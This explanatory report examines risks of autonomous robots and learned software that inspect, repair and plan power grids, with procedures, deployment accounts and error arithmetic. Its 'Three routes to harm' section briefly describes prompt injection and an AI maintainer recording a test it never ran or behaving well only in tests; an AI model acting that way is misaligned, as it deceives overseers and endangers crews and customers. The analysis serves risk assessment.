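# Risks of autonomous systems that maintain critical infrastructure and could also disrupt it

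## How infrastructure is maintained, and why repair access is also access to disrupt

Electricity, water, gas, communications and transport are lifeline systems, meaning that people come to harm quickly when one of them stops. Their parts wear out, so utilities employ crews to inspect, repair and replace them. Learned systems, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote, now do some of that work. An autonomous maintainer is a learned system, with or without a robot body, that inspects, builds or repairs infrastructure and takes some actions without a person approving each one. Repairing a power line usually requires switching it off first, so a maintainer needs controls that can also cause a blackout.

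### Generators, lines and relays

Power stations generate electricity, transformers raise its voltage, and transmission lines carry it long distances, typically at 115 to 765 kilovolts in North America, according to IEEE's overview *Power Grid*. High voltage reduces the energy lost as heat in the wires. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power, which cuts the loss to a quarter because the loss grows with the square of the current. Substations near towns lower the voltage again and house switches, measuring instruments and protection equipment. Distribution lines then carry the power to homes and businesses. The generators and the high-voltage network together make up the bulk power system, where a failure can affect a much larger area than a failure on one street.

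Power lines store no electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. Grid operators keep that balance. The 48 contiguous US states have 66 of them, according to Science News Explores' *What is the electric grid?* One, PJM Interconnection, runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Control-room staff at PJM and elsewhere watch measurements from substations and can open or close circuit breakers (switches that can interrupt very large currents) from many miles away. The computers and networks that make this possible are called operational technology (OT). NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

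A short circuit can wreck a transformer in well under a second, which is too fast for people in a control room to respond, so protection relays deal with it. *Management of Protective Relay Settings* (Johnson, Stauffer and colleagues, 2021) defines a relay as a device that measures physical or electrical properties to detect dangerous conditions and then de-energises the equipment, for instance by tripping a breaker. It is one of the maintenance manuals published by the Bureau of Reclamation, a US federal agency that runs dams, hydroelectric plants and pumping stations in the western states. Another, *Operation, Maintenance, and Field Test Procedures for Protective Relays and Associated Circuits* (Price, Myers and DeHaan, 2011), says a relay must shut equipment down when something is wrong and must not do so at any other time. A failure of either kind is called a misoperation.

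Whether a relay is more likely to trip needlessly or miss a fault depends heavily on its settings, the thresholds and delays that determine when it acts. Engineers calculate these settings from studies of the faults and loads the local grid could produce. A new generator or line can make old settings wrong, so the U.S. Bureau of Reclamation requires them to be re-evaluated every five years.

### The N-1 criterion

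Components fail on every grid, so planners usually follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep running after the loss of any single major component, without overloads, unacceptable voltages or customers losing supply. Engineers check this with software that removes one component at a time from a model of the grid, recalculates the flows and lists every limit that would be exceeded, as IEEE's *Power system security* describes.

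In a hypothetical grid, three identical lines, each able to carry 600 megawatts, feed a city that needs 800. If one fails, the other two carry 400 each and the city keeps its power, so the grid meets the N-1 rule. When a crew takes one line out for repair, the city still has power, but the grid no longer meets the rule. If either remaining line fails, the last one would have to carry all 800 megawatts, more than it can handle. The grid would still meet the rule if the crew waited for a mild spring night when the city needs only 550 megawatts, because one line could carry that alone.

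The N-1 guarantee takes no account of how probable an outage is or how large an area would lose power, according to SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. It also covers only one loss at a time, so if a failure leaves a grid out of compliance, European rules require the operator to restore compliance "as soon as reasonably practicable", according to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*. North American planners also test a short list of combined failures. California ISO's *Contingency Category Comparison*, a slide from that operator's 2015–16 planning cycle, includes a fault with a stuck breaker, a fault where a relay without a backup fails to operate, and the loss of circuits that share a tower. The slide has no category for a wrong setting copied to relays at many substations.

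### One repair, step by step

Suppose an inspector's infrared camera shows a hot joint on a circuit breaker in the switchyard of a hydroelectric plant. Reclamation's crews would handle it roughly as described below. Other utilities use different forms and job titles but do the work in much the same order.

Inspection requires permission to read images, temperatures, load records and site drawings. Most of this access is harmless, but network diagrams, equipment inventories and logic diagrams have "enduring value" and appeal strongly to attackers, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight US and foreign partner agencies. Read access can also be hard to separate from write access. Price and colleagues remind technicians that the manufacturers' software for viewing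 a relay's settings can also change them.

Someone then has to decide what the hot joint means. This requires permission to enter a judgement in the utility's records, which other people will act on. A wrong judgement either takes a healthy breaker out of service or leaves a failing one in. CISA describes a fictional tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk CISA names in that example is premature replacement. It seems at least as serious for a generator to fail without warning because everyone trusted a forecast that missed the problem.

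The next step is the outage. In Reclamation's procedure, set out in *Hazardous Energy Control Program* (Summers, Arend and colleagues, 2019), the job supervisor requests a "clearance", the formal arrangement under which a crew may work on isolated equipment. An operations supervisor decides whether the plant can spare the breaker and coordinates with neighbouring organisations where necessary. Whoever holds this permission chooses which equipment is out of service, and when. This allows the harm in the three-line example, where two outages that are each reasonable can together leave no margin.

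Isolation is the step with the most safeguards. The operations supervisor writes a switching program, a list of every device to operate, in order, with the lock or tag that will hold each in place. A second operations supervisor checks and signs it. A switchman then carries it out, and must stop and call in under any of five conditions:

- the instruction is unclear
- the switchman believes it is wrong
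- equipment operates unexpectedly
- a device is not in the position the program shows
- the next step could create a danger

The keys to the locks go into a lockbox. The job supervisor adds a personal lock to the box, verifies the position of every device and tests that the equipment is dead. Each worker then adds a personal lock, and no one may work under another person's lock. Where the job requires it, a qualified electrical worker also connects the dead conductors to earth, in case something re-energises them.

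At this stage, the maintainer has permission to open breakers. Opening the wrong breaker cuts off customers, and leaving a device closed by mistake can kill a member of the crew. The same command can open a breaker for a repair or black out a district, and the breaker responds identically in both cases. The two uses differ in their timing, the state of the rest of the grid and the paperwork, all of which are external to the breaker. The central difficulty with repair access is that a utility cannot grant the power to disconnect equipment for good reasons only, though it can limit how many breakers a maintainer may operate or require a second approval.

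To make the repair, the crew needs permission to touch the equipment, and bad work can injure people or leave a fault that shows up later. When a job leaves the line energised, Reclamation issues a "hot line order", under which staff disable the automatic features that would switch the line back on after a trip, and the job supervisor stays at the site throughout. Summers and colleagues forbid such an order while anyone is working on that line's protective relays.

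If the new breaker requires new relay settings, the crew needs one more permission, which may be the most delicate. Reclamation allows no setting change without a qualified relay engineer's approval. Engineers peer-review new settings, and staff record the "as-found" and "as-left" values, meaning those before and after the work. These precautions matter because a wrong setting can go unnoticed. A relay rarely has to act, and one that will not trip looks the same as one that will until a fault occurs or someone tests it.

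Testing carries its own hazards. The tester needs permission to feed in artificial signals and to disable protection temporarily. Price and colleagues warn that testing equipment in service can accidentally trip it, which sometimes also sets off fire suppression. Removing a relay for testing often leaves the equipment behind it with less protection or none, and a test switch left in the wrong position afterwards disables that protection. Price and colleagues still prefer automated testing, which is faster and more repeatable, provided a qualified person has validated the procedure first.

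Returning equipment to service reverses the isolation steps. Workers remove their earthing connections and locks, the job supervisor inspects the site and signs the clearance back, and the operations supervisor prepares a second switching program, which again needs a second signature. This program gives permission to close a breaker. Closing it causes a short circuit if an earthing connection is still in place, and may kill anyone still at work.

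At least four people besides the crew took part in the job, or five if the settings changed. This division protects better against mistakes than against malice, since a switchman at the panel can open the wrong breaker whatever the switching program lists. Still, an ordinary error has to get past several people who each have a reason to look for it. An autonomous maintainer that wrote, checked and carried out the program would merge those roles into one. Among the five stopping conditions, "believes it is wrong" requires doubt at the right moment, and a utility would need evidence that a learned system stops when a good switchman would.

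### Water, gas, rail and communications

The same pattern holds outside electricity. Summers and colleagues require a clearance for water passages and for high-pressure air, water and oil systems, as well as for circuits of 600 volts or more. A valve or gate takes the place of the breaker. Gas crews shut off a section of pipe, railways close a stretch of track, and telephone companies reroute traffic around the equipment they are about to open. According to NIST, every kind of critical infrastructure uses OT, and CISA lists the controls of dams, wastewater plants and road traffic as examples of OT that can injure people.

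These systems also depend on the grid, because water pumps, railway signals, electric trains, mobile-phone masts and many gas compressors need electricity. Some can keep working for a time during a power cut. Water towers and the pressure already in gas pipes maintain supply for a while, and batteries or diesel generators power many communications sites for some hours. The grid depends on these systems too. Gas-fired power stations need gas, and Johnson and colleagues count communications among the parts of a relay system, because some protection works only if substations can signal to one another.

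### Three kinds of maintainer

An autonomous maintainer's share of this access depends on what it does. Advisory software reads data and makes recommendations. Control software can change settings or operate equipment. Robots physically act on the equipment.

Advisory software is the easiest kind to isolate. CISA recommends pushing data out of the OT network to wherever the tool runs, so that the tool never has a standing connection back in. A recommendation can then do harm only if a person follows it. This offers some protection, but less than it seems. If operators routinely approve every recommendation, the software is close to being in control, and CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may miss what the AI missed and lose the skill of running equipment by hand.

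Control software cannot be kept separate from the equipment it runs. CISA notes that certain modern industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping a process in a known safe state. CISA and its partner agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and keeping a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation. They write that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

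*Multi-Aerial Robotic System for Power Line Inspection and Maintenance* (Ollero, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) usefully divides robots by task into those that inspect long stretches of line, those that install devices on the cables, and those that assist human crews at height. Such robots are attractive because the cables hang 10 to 50 metres up at tens or hundreds of kilovolts. But a system's physical form is a poor guide to how much access it has. A drone that only photographs insulators has about the same power to disrupt as advisory software, apart from the chance of crashing into the line. One of the crew-assistance robots checks whether a line carries voltage. It operates no switches, but a wrong reading could still kill a worker.

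### Three routes to harm

A breaker can open at the wrong moment, or a relay can end up with the wrong setting, for quite different reasons.

One way an autonomous maintenance system can disrupt infrastructure is by mistake. It might misread a thermal image, work from an outdated drawing or meet a situation unlike anything in its training data, and then take the wrong action while carrying out its operators' instructions.

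Another risk is outside attack. An attacker can take over the system's access, tamper with its data, or use prompt injection, which means planting text in material the system reads so that it treats the text as an instruction. In these cases the system may be working exactly as designed, but on inputs the attacker chose.

The remaining route is the system's own misconduct, in which it acts against its operators' instructions with no attacker involved. For example, training might have rewarded completed jobs so strongly that the system records a test it never ran. The line between misconduct and error is not sharp, but a workable rule is to call an action an error if correct information would have changed it, and misconduct if the system had that information and went ahead anyway.

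The remedy for a harmful action depends on its cause. Testing on realistic cases finds many errors because similar inputs tend to produce similar mistakes. It is less effective against an attacker, who looks for cases nobody tested, and even less effective against a system that behaves well in tests but not in service. Investigators cannot tell which of these happened by examining the breaker. They need a record of what the system read, decided and did, and CISA cautions that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be difficult to produce.

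## What learned systems already inspect, build and repair

State Grid Corporation of China, which runs the grid in 26 of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions, planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for roughly 6.8 billion yuan, according to Li Jiaqi's *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* in the Chinese outlet Jiemian. Yang's *China plans to invest billions on a robot army to run its power grid* converts this to US$1 billion. Jiemian's English page prints $9.4 billion, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. Most of the robots would only inspect equipment, but some would handle live conductors.

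| Robot type | Number | Budget (yuan) | Budget per robot (yuan) | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 | Inspecting substations, lines and mountainous terrain |
| Dual-arm | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 | Handling equipment, responding to faults |
| Humanoid | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5 million | Live-line work |

These hardware budgets add up to 5.8 billion yuan. The other billion is for research, development and training. Humanoids make up only 6% of the robots but 43% of the hardware budget, so State Grid was prepared to pay much more per robot for machines that do more than inspect.

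It is much less clear how many robots have arrived. Li Jiaqi attributes the plan to people familiar with the matter, while Yang writes that Jiemian saw an internal company document. Later Chinese articles repeat the same figures without independently confirming them. The plan scheduled pilot orders for the first quarter of 2026, large purchases for the third and follow-up purchases for the fourth, but neither State Grid nor its suppliers seem to have published a count of deliveries. Gasgoo's *UBTECH Partners with Shenhao Technology* (2026) reports that in July the robot maker UBTech and the power-equipment firm Shenhao agreed to work together on maintenance for State Grid and its southern neighbour, China Southern Power Grid. The agreement did not involve handing over any robots.

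The best recent evidence on progress comes from industry insiders, who told the business outlet Yicai in November that the sector was still running small trials and needed several more years to reach large-scale use (Lin, 2026, *机器人投入电力现场*). That timeline is hard to reconcile with State Grid's reported targets of 30% robot "penetration" in key regions in 2026 and more than 80% in 2027. State Grid can build on a 1 billion yuan deal it signed with the firm Deep Robotics in 2023, which covered more than 1,000 of China's roughly 100,000 substations.

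The number of trials is also weak evidence that the robots work, since a utility might run a trial because the government asked for one. In June 2026 two Chinese government bodies told centrally owned companies to pick at least ten settings each for training humanoids on real sites, according to an earlier Yicai article, *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远* (Lin, 2026).

### Robots that inspect

Inspection is the most mature use. Guangdong Power Grid, a China Southern subsidiary, has more than 10,000 drones that fly about 500,000 missions a year, according to Li Wenfang (2026), in *Guangdong power company trains robots for key tasks*. That is about one flight per drone per week. Early in 2026 the company's Jiangmen bureau added software that writes flight plans and chooses routes, which cut preparation from 30 minutes to one minute.

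Other robots travel on the line itself. In Kunming, China Southern uses a snake-shaped robot on 10-kilovolt lines. It gets past obstacles without a driver and looks for hazards with infrared, thermal and laser sensors, according to Xinhua's *Meet snake-shaped robot patrolling China's power lines* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Snake-like robot crawls along power lines to inspect safety* (2026) adds that it can work around the clock and diagnose problems itself. Crossing obstacles is an advance if it works reliably, because line fittings and towers stop simple rolling robots, and earlier designs that could climb past them were slow and heavy. Both articles are short, though, and give no count of robots or figures for missed defects.

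At China Southern's Huangpu bureau in Guangzhou, humanoid and four-legged robots recognise faults with more than 90% accuracy and replace over 80% of repetitive manual inspection, according to company material that Lin cites. A utility also needs to know how many faults the robots miss and how many false alarms they raise, because an accuracy figure alone can be misleading. If 10 joints out of 1,000 are faulty, software that labels every joint healthy is 99% accurate but finds none of the faults.

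Ollero and colleagues report that kind of detail for the ten aerial robots they demonstrated in October 2023, along 10 km of real power lines in a simulated aftermath of a storm. They developed or customised these machines, so their measurements aren't independent, but they describe their methods and include unflattering numbers. One drone has to find the cables in its camera image before it can follow them. Its detector learned from 30,000 simulated pictures and no real ones. By one of two scoring methods, 92% of its detections were really lines (its precision), and it found 77% of the lines in the test images (its recall). The classical method it replaced found only 32%. A drone takes many pictures of the same cable, so missing it in one matters less, but finding a cable is much easier than finding a crack in one of its fittings.

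Another of the team's drones built a three-dimensional map during a 3.7 km flight and labelled the lines, towers, soil and vegetation. Utilities traditionally collect such data by helicopter, and processing it in the office takes weeks. They use the maps to find trees that have grown too close to a line, so faster mapping could prevent some faults and fires.

In the United States, National Grid is deploying autonomous machines that inspect substations with thermal, acoustic and visual sensors, according to T&D World's *DLC Integrates Robotics and Physical AI for a Smarter, Safer Power Grid*, an article by staff of the Pittsburgh utility Duquesne Light. Similar robots are appearing in other industries. On 2 September 2026, inspectors in Beijing tested one that moves by itself along the outer wall of a pressure vessel and measures the metal's thickness continuously, where a human inspector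 would measure at selected points. Continuous scanning should leave fewer blind spots, but one field test is not enough to establish the claim in The Beijing News' *Beijing Sees First-ever Intelligent Inspection* (2026) that it eliminates them.

The robots take each photograph and thickness reading without human approval, which isn't needed until someone has to decide whether a defect is real and worth an outage. It is unclear from the announcements whether a person reviews everything the robots record or only what the software flags. If people review only what is flagged, they won't see defects that the software misses.

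### Robots that work on live lines

Live-line work means repairing a power line while it carries electricity, so that customers keep their supply. Workers wear heavy insulating gear and work from a raised bucket, where they risk falls and electric shock.

At 5 a.m. on 25 August 2025, staff of State Grid's Zhenjiang company used a robot to repair a damaged insulator on a 10-kilovolt line, and the job took 20 minutes, according to China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025). An insulator holds the wire up while preventing current from reaching the pole. ChinaNews' *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026) describes a comparable job in April 2026, in which a robot fitted rings for earthing and testing to a line 2,980 metres above sea level. Taken together, the two accounts give a fairly full picture of how such a job goes:

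1. A truck with an insulated boom lifts the robot to the line, following commands from an operator on the ground.
2. The robot senses its surroundings and works out where each wire is.
3. Its software plans a path for the two arms.
4. The robot secures the wire and strips off the insulating cover where the new part will go.
5. It fits the part. At Gannan, this meant aligning each ring on the bare wire and tightening bolts with a socket wrench.

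The operator holds a remote control throughout, and at Gannan used it to run the whole process. The Zhenjiang account is less clear. It says that the robot located wires and planned its work independently, but also that the operator directed the stripping and gripping by remote control. Most likely, software handles perception and the fine movement of the arms, while a person starts and supervises each stage, which would make these robots only partly autonomous.

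The performance claims come from the utilities themselves and should be treated with caution. Zhenjiang reports an efficiency gain of more than 60% and Gannan one of about 55%, but neither describes the comparison. Zhenjiang also says that it carried out more than 50 live-line jobs by the end of July 2025 and avoided more than 500 hours of outages. The robot can't account for those results, at least not that summer, because the August repair was its first live-line job of the season. The safety benefit is easier to believe, because a worker on the ground cannot fall from the line.

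Xinhua's *Robot takes on high-voltage maintenance in China's Luoyang* (2026) reports another such job in November, again at 10 kilovolts, a local distribution voltage. According to Yang, State Grid also wants humanoid and dual-arm robots to help maintain its ultra-high-voltage network. Lin describes live-line work, complex repairs and sudden faults as the industry's technical dividing line, because one wrong movement can damage equipment or hurt someone.

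A live-line robot can cause an outage even without permission to open breakers. If its arm or a loose wire bridges two conductors, the resulting short circuit will cause protection relays to disconnect the line.

### Robots that operate switches

Two humanoid robots arrived in 2026 at a gas-fired power station in Neijiang, in Sichuan province, to isolate and re-energise 6-kilovolt equipment in the switchgear room, a job that involves operating breakers, according to Liu and Liu (2026), in *这一川企首批“人形机器人员工”试岗*. In August they were still practising, mostly by navigating the narrow aisles between cabinets, and the plant expected them to start work in November. A manager there, Yang Yusen, said the robots would carry out the standard switching procedure independently while staff kept a safe distance. There are good reasons to use robots for this work, because people doing it can suffer burns from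 electric arcs, open the wrong cabinet or make a mistake in the switching sequence.

In the hydroelectric repair described earlier, the switchman did this job, which included knowing when to stop. The Neijiang robots use cameras and radar to check the state of a switch as they turn it, which should help them notice a device in the wrong position. Liu and Liu do not say who issues the switching order or what a robot does when the order itself looks mistaken. The potential damage is limited for now, because circuits at this voltage in a power station usually supply the plant's own pumps and fans. A serious error might shut down a generating unit, but a grid that meets the N-1 criterion can survive that.

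China Southern held a contest to test how well other robots handle such work. It drew 93 teams from 140 organisations, and a round in simulation cut them to 15 (Lin, 2026, *机器人走上作业一线！电力行业首个具身智能应用大赛开启实操*). On 3 November 2026 the remaining teams began three tasks at a training site in Dongguan: inspecting a substation, carrying out an emergency disconnection and checking for voltage before someone replaces a meter. Several teams said that a real site was much harder than a laboratory, where floor friction and equipment positions are ideal.

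Many of the robots failed at the cabinet doors. Lin reports that Liang Shouyu, who heads AI research at China Southern's digital subsidiary, blamed poor decision-making over long tasks. Liang also said that many robot demonstrations on the market follow movements that engineers scripted in advance. A contest run by a prospective buyer is better evidence than a supplier's video, although Lin does not give the scores, which would make it stronger.

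American utilities are at an earlier stage. Con Edison is developing semi-autonomous machines that slide breakers into and out of their connections, a task called racking, according to T&D World. The Pittsburgh Robotics Network, an industry group that works with Duquesne Light, chose closing overhead high-voltage devices as the top candidate for a pilot at the utility, partly because crews do it every day. The pilot is only a proposal, but it involves one of the riskiest moments in a repair, when a crew member may still be touching the line.

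For now, a person supervises most of these machines, but Liang expects that to change. Liang told Lin that utilities running hundreds or thousands of robots at once could not rely on people to step in remotely, so each robot would need to handle problems nearly as well as a human. If that is right, human approval of each action is limited to the trial stage, and the business case for large fleets depends on removing it. The safety record of supervised robots is not evidence of how safe unsupervised ones would be.

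### Robots that build

Construction robots mostly attach hardware to lines that already exist. The American manufacturer PLP and its partner FulcrumAir have robots that fit spacers, which keep neighbouring wires from striking each other, and bird diverters, which make a line easier for birds to see. Ollero and colleagues report that one model installs 150 spacers a day and another up to 400 diverters, and that people drive both by remote control. Werner reports in *Robots Automate Overhead Power Line Installation* that the two companies have agreed to develop more automated machines, but those are still plans.

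The autonomous versions are research prototypes. Ollero and colleagues built a 45 kg flying robot that finds a line, perches on it without a pilot and rolls along it to install spacers, diverters or charging stations for other drones. They designed and tested it for live lines of up to 125 kilovolts. It flies for 17 minutes and carries one device at a time, so its daily output is far below that of the remote-controlled machines. A smaller prototype carries four devices but can fit only a custom-made diverter. None of these robots erects a tower or strings a new cable.

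### Software that studies and plans the grid

Learned systems also help decide how the grid should run. One of the better-documented examples is GridMind (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), a research prototype that lets an engineer study a grid by typing questions in ordinary English. Its developers work at Argonne National Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy funds.

Language models are unreliable at long calculations, so GridMind uses conventional software to run two kinds of study. An optimal power flow calculation finds the cheapest set of generator outputs that meets demand everywhere without overloading a line or pushing a voltage outside its allowed range. A contingency analysis is the N-1 check described earlier.

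If an engineer asks GridMind to raise the demand at one point to 50 megawatts, the language model interprets the request, looks up the current state of the model grid and sends a structured command to a solver, the program that does the calculation. Other code then checks that the solver reached an answer and that the power entering and leaving each point balances to within a tight tolerance. The language model writes its reply only after these checks, and it must take every number from the solver's stored output. If a check fails, GridMind can try another algorithm, ask the engineer to clarify, or adjust the solver's tolerances. Loosening a tolerance can turn a failed check into a pass, so the engineer ought to know when that has happened.

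This design guards well against invented numbers but less well against poor judgement. In one example from Jin and colleagues, removing a single line from a standard test grid pushes two other lines to 118% and 121% of their capacity and lowers the voltage at one point to 92.8% of its normal value. The solver calculates those figures. The language model then weighs the overloads against the low voltage and ranks this failure against others to show the engineer which matter most. No solver checks the ranking, so an engineer who reads only the top of the list relies on the language model's judgement, even though every figure in the list is correct.

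Jin and colleagues tested six language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all six passed every optimal power flow test on a standard grid with 118 connection points. The largest test grid had 300 connection points, while models of real regional grids have many thousands. The language models date from 2025, so newer ones could probably handle harder requests. GridMind works only on a model of a grid and has no connection to breakers, so a person has to act on its answers. It also calls most of its language models over the internet, so it depends on their suppliers. Li Jiaqi says State Grid, by contrast, prefers robots that can run locally and are compatible with its own AI model.

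China Southern Power Grid's planning agent, MegaWatt Yunrui, produced a planning report for a local distribution network in 10 minutes during a live demonstration in July 2026, according to a company press release (China Southern Power Grid, 2026). The report assessed risks and recommended a layout for the grid. The release gives no measure of the plan's quality. Planning mistakes are slow to take effect, because a utility must approve and build a new line before a bad layout can hurt anyone. But an engineer needs far longer than 10 minutes to check such a report properly, and a utility that produces many more plans without adding reviewers will check each one less thoroughly.

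### How skilled the robots are

The newest robots learn mostly by imitation. A person guides the robot through the same task hundreds of times by remote control, and engineers train a model on the recordings, a roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He had designed a set of tasks to be beyond such methods and expected some, such as inserting a key, to require a sense of force. Robots with only cameras managed them within months. Every repair an operator completes by remote control today can therefore become training data for a robot that works alone. Lin describes grid companies and robot makers pursuing roughly this cycle.

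Google DeepMind's results show that robots' skills were still uneven in mid-2026. A humanoid using its Gemini Robotics 2 model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It picked objects up from a shelf 76% of the time and from the floor 46%. The gap between the bulb tasks matters for maintenance because a repair usually means removing one part and fitting another. Google DeepMind measured these rates itself and acknowledges that tasks needing several fingers remain difficult.

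General-purpose language models can control robots too. In Anthropic's experiments, they mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. No leading model at the time could control a humanoid without such a controller, though newer models were clearly better at adjusting their strategies. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* notes that language models are slow because they pause to think between commands, and that they may be less reliable than established robotic systems, but predicts that engineers will overcome both problems.

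These success rates are less adequate for long jobs, because a robot must succeed at every step. Liang describes opening one switch in a substation as a job of about eight steps, from planning a route and opening the cabinet to closing the door and returning. If a robot succeeded at each step 92% of the time, as Google DeepMind's did at unscrewing a bulb, and failures were independent, it would complete the job only about half the time. Completing 99% of jobs would require about 99.9% success at each step. This estimate is rough because real robots can retry some steps, but it helps explain why Lin writes that the reliability of key actions must approach 100%.

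For infrastructure, the kind of failure matters at least as much as the failure rate. A plain success rate gives equal weight to a robot that stops at a cabinet door, which wastes an hour, and one that turns the wrong switch, which may cut power to a hospital.

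## How a missed defect or a faulty repair becomes an outage

Most inspection and repair errors don't cause an outage immediately. The grid has spare lines and backup relays, so a defective part or faulty repair can stay in service for months until a storm or short circuit puts it under strain. Meanwhile, the records list the equipment as healthy, so nobody has a reason to check it again.

### One error from start to finish

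In a hypothetical substation, a drone photographs a current transformer, the device that measures a line's current for the protection relay. Rain has left a dark streak down the transformer's side, and the inspection model labels the streak an oil leak. An engineer glances at the photograph and agrees. A crew then takes the line out of service and replaces the undamaged transformer.

A maintenance crew opens several test switches so that no stray signal can trip a breaker while they work. Afterwards they close all but one, by mistake leaving open the switch that carries the relay's trip signal to the breaker. A technician tests the relay by feeding it an artificial fault current, and it responds correctly, but nobody checks that the breaker opens. The line goes back into service and carries power normally, because the breaker doesn't need a trip signal until there is a fault.

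Five months later, lightning strikes the line. The relay detects the short circuit and signals the breaker to open, but the open switch blocks the signal. After a short delay that gives the nearer equipment time to clear the fault, relays at neighbouring substations disconnect every line feeding the fault. The whole substation and the town it supplies lose power. If the switch had been closed, only the struck line would have lost power, perhaps for a few seconds.

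The path from a missed defect to an outage is usually shorter. If the model overlooks a cracked insulator, the crack does little harm in dry weather, but in a storm, water and dirt let current flow to the tower. The relay trips the line, as it should, and a grid that meets the N-1 criterion keeps running. Customers lose power if another line is already out for repair, or if they depend on that line alone, as many homes do. The grid therefore tends to lose one component to a missed defect, but it can lose several after a repair that disables protection.

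### Why a learned inspector goes wrong

Training adjusts an inspection model until its answers match the labels on a set of photographs. The model can learn any visual pattern that improves the match, including patterns unrelated to damage. If most of the rusty fittings in the training set appear against a grey sky, the model may rely partly on the sky's colour to identify rust.

Models can miss defects on unfamiliar equipment for a similar reason. A standard classifier trained only on glass insulators has no examples of how polymer ones fail, but it must still assign one of its existing labels. Infrared inspection depends on load and weather. At half load, a loose joint produces only a quarter of the heat it does at full load, and wind carries some of that away. A joint that stands out in an infrared image on a hot, still afternoon may look healthy on a cool, windy morning. Photographs also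 miss cracks on the side of an insulator facing away from the camera.

More varied training images would help, but defects are rare and utilities often treat their inspection data as proprietary, according to *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026). Many studies therefore report results on only a few examples of each defect.

In *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues at State Grid's research institute in Sichuan measured how much seemingly small details can matter. They built a benchmark from a public collection of drone photographs of power lines and used it to compare conventional image classifiers with vision-language models, which are language models that also accept pictures. Both had to classify each part as sound or as having one of six kinds of defect.

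One of the language models beat a standard classifier, ResNet-50, by 20.5 percentage points when the classifier received images only 224 pixels wide. The gap vanished when the researchers gave the classifier about as many pixels as the language model. A camera further from the tower also captures fewer pixels of each part, so distance alone could plausibly make a good inspection model perform poorly.

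In another test, across 14 towers, ResNet-50 recognised 95% of the examples in an average category, and a language model called Qwen recognised 91%. Zhang and colleagues ran this test three times with different random seeds, the numbers that set an experiment's random elements. Qwen's score had a standard deviation of 6.2 points between runs, against 0.5 for ResNet-50. A utility that trained a model like Qwen only once could, by chance, get one that was noticeably better or worse at inspection.

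These averages are good, but they are poor evidence of performance on rare defects. The seven-condition test included only four pictures of peeling paint, and the training set had none. Two categories with a total of nine test pictures could change an average score by 22.9 points.

The models were also allowed to answer that they couldn't judge a picture. One gave that answer for 20% of the defective parts and recorded no misses. That is sensible if a person then checks those parts, but if the utility treats them as sound, it misses a fifth of its defects.

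*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI agents in power systems, robotics and two other fields lack safety guarantees that hold when conditions shift. The survey points to a practice from vehicle safety in which engineers define the conditions a system should work in, and the system must detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback. An inspection drone could easily detect high wind and stay grounded. Detecting an unfamiliar type of insulator is harder, because a model can misidentify it with high confidence.

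### What 10,000 inspections produce

Suppose a utility has 10,000 components, of which 50 are defective. Its inspection model finds 95% of the defects and wrongly flags 2% of the sound parts. On average:

- The model finds 47.5 defects and misses 2.5.
- It also flags 199 of the 9,950 sound parts.
- That makes about 247 alarms, of which only 19% are real.
- If every alarm leads to a repair, and one repair in 200 introduces a fault, the repairs create about 1.2 new faults.

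The utility is much better off, with about 3.7 faults instead of 50. But a third of the remaining faults are new, and roughly four in five of those are in parts that were originally sound. These faults are also hard to find because the records list the parts as recently repaired.

Whether repairs remove more faults than they add depends on how rare defects are. If only one of the 10,000 components were defective, the model would still raise about 200 false alarms, and the repairs would add about as many faults as they removed.

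Having a person check each alarm before a crew opens the equipment helps, though perhaps less than expected. If the reviewer rejects 90% of the false alarms, the number of jobs falls from 247 to 67 and new faults fall from 1.2 to 0.3. If the reviewer also dismisses one real defect, the total number of faults returns to about where it was. The main gain is that crews do 180 fewer jobs.

False alarms also complicate the choice of a model. A more cautious model might miss only 2% of defects but flag 5% of sound parts. Among the 10,000 components, it would find 1.5 more defects and raise 298.5 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if a missed defect does more than 199 times as much harm as a false alarm.

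In Zhang and colleagues' test of whether parts were defective or sound, 38% of the parts were defective, and the same calculation gives a ratio of only 1.6. They warn that a ratio calculated on a benchmark does not carry over to the field, where defects are about a hundred times rarer. Still, if a part's failure could start a wildfire, finding the defect may justify 199 false alarms.

The best argument for machine inspectors is that they can inspect much more often than people. Suppose a person inspects a line once a year and finds 95% of its defects, while a drone finds only 80% but flies four times a year. If the drone's misses were independent, a defect would escape all four flights 0.16% of the time, compared with 5% for the person. Machines should also be more consistent, because software applies the same threshold to the last photograph of the day as to the first. A tired inspector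 may apply a different one, and two inspectors may disagree about the same crack.

It is optimistic to assume that each flight's errors are independent, though. If the drone cannot see a crack from its usual position, it will miss that crack on every flight, and the same inspection system will repeat its mistakes wherever a utility uses it. More flights also produce more false alarms. In the example above, four rounds would produce nearly 800 a year, although many would concern the same parts. Utilities can reduce both problems by varying the camera's position and comparing new pictures with old ones, since real damage tends to grow, unlike a rain streak. The case for frequent machine inspection is strong, provided that utilities check each alarm before making a repair.

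### How often people get it wrong

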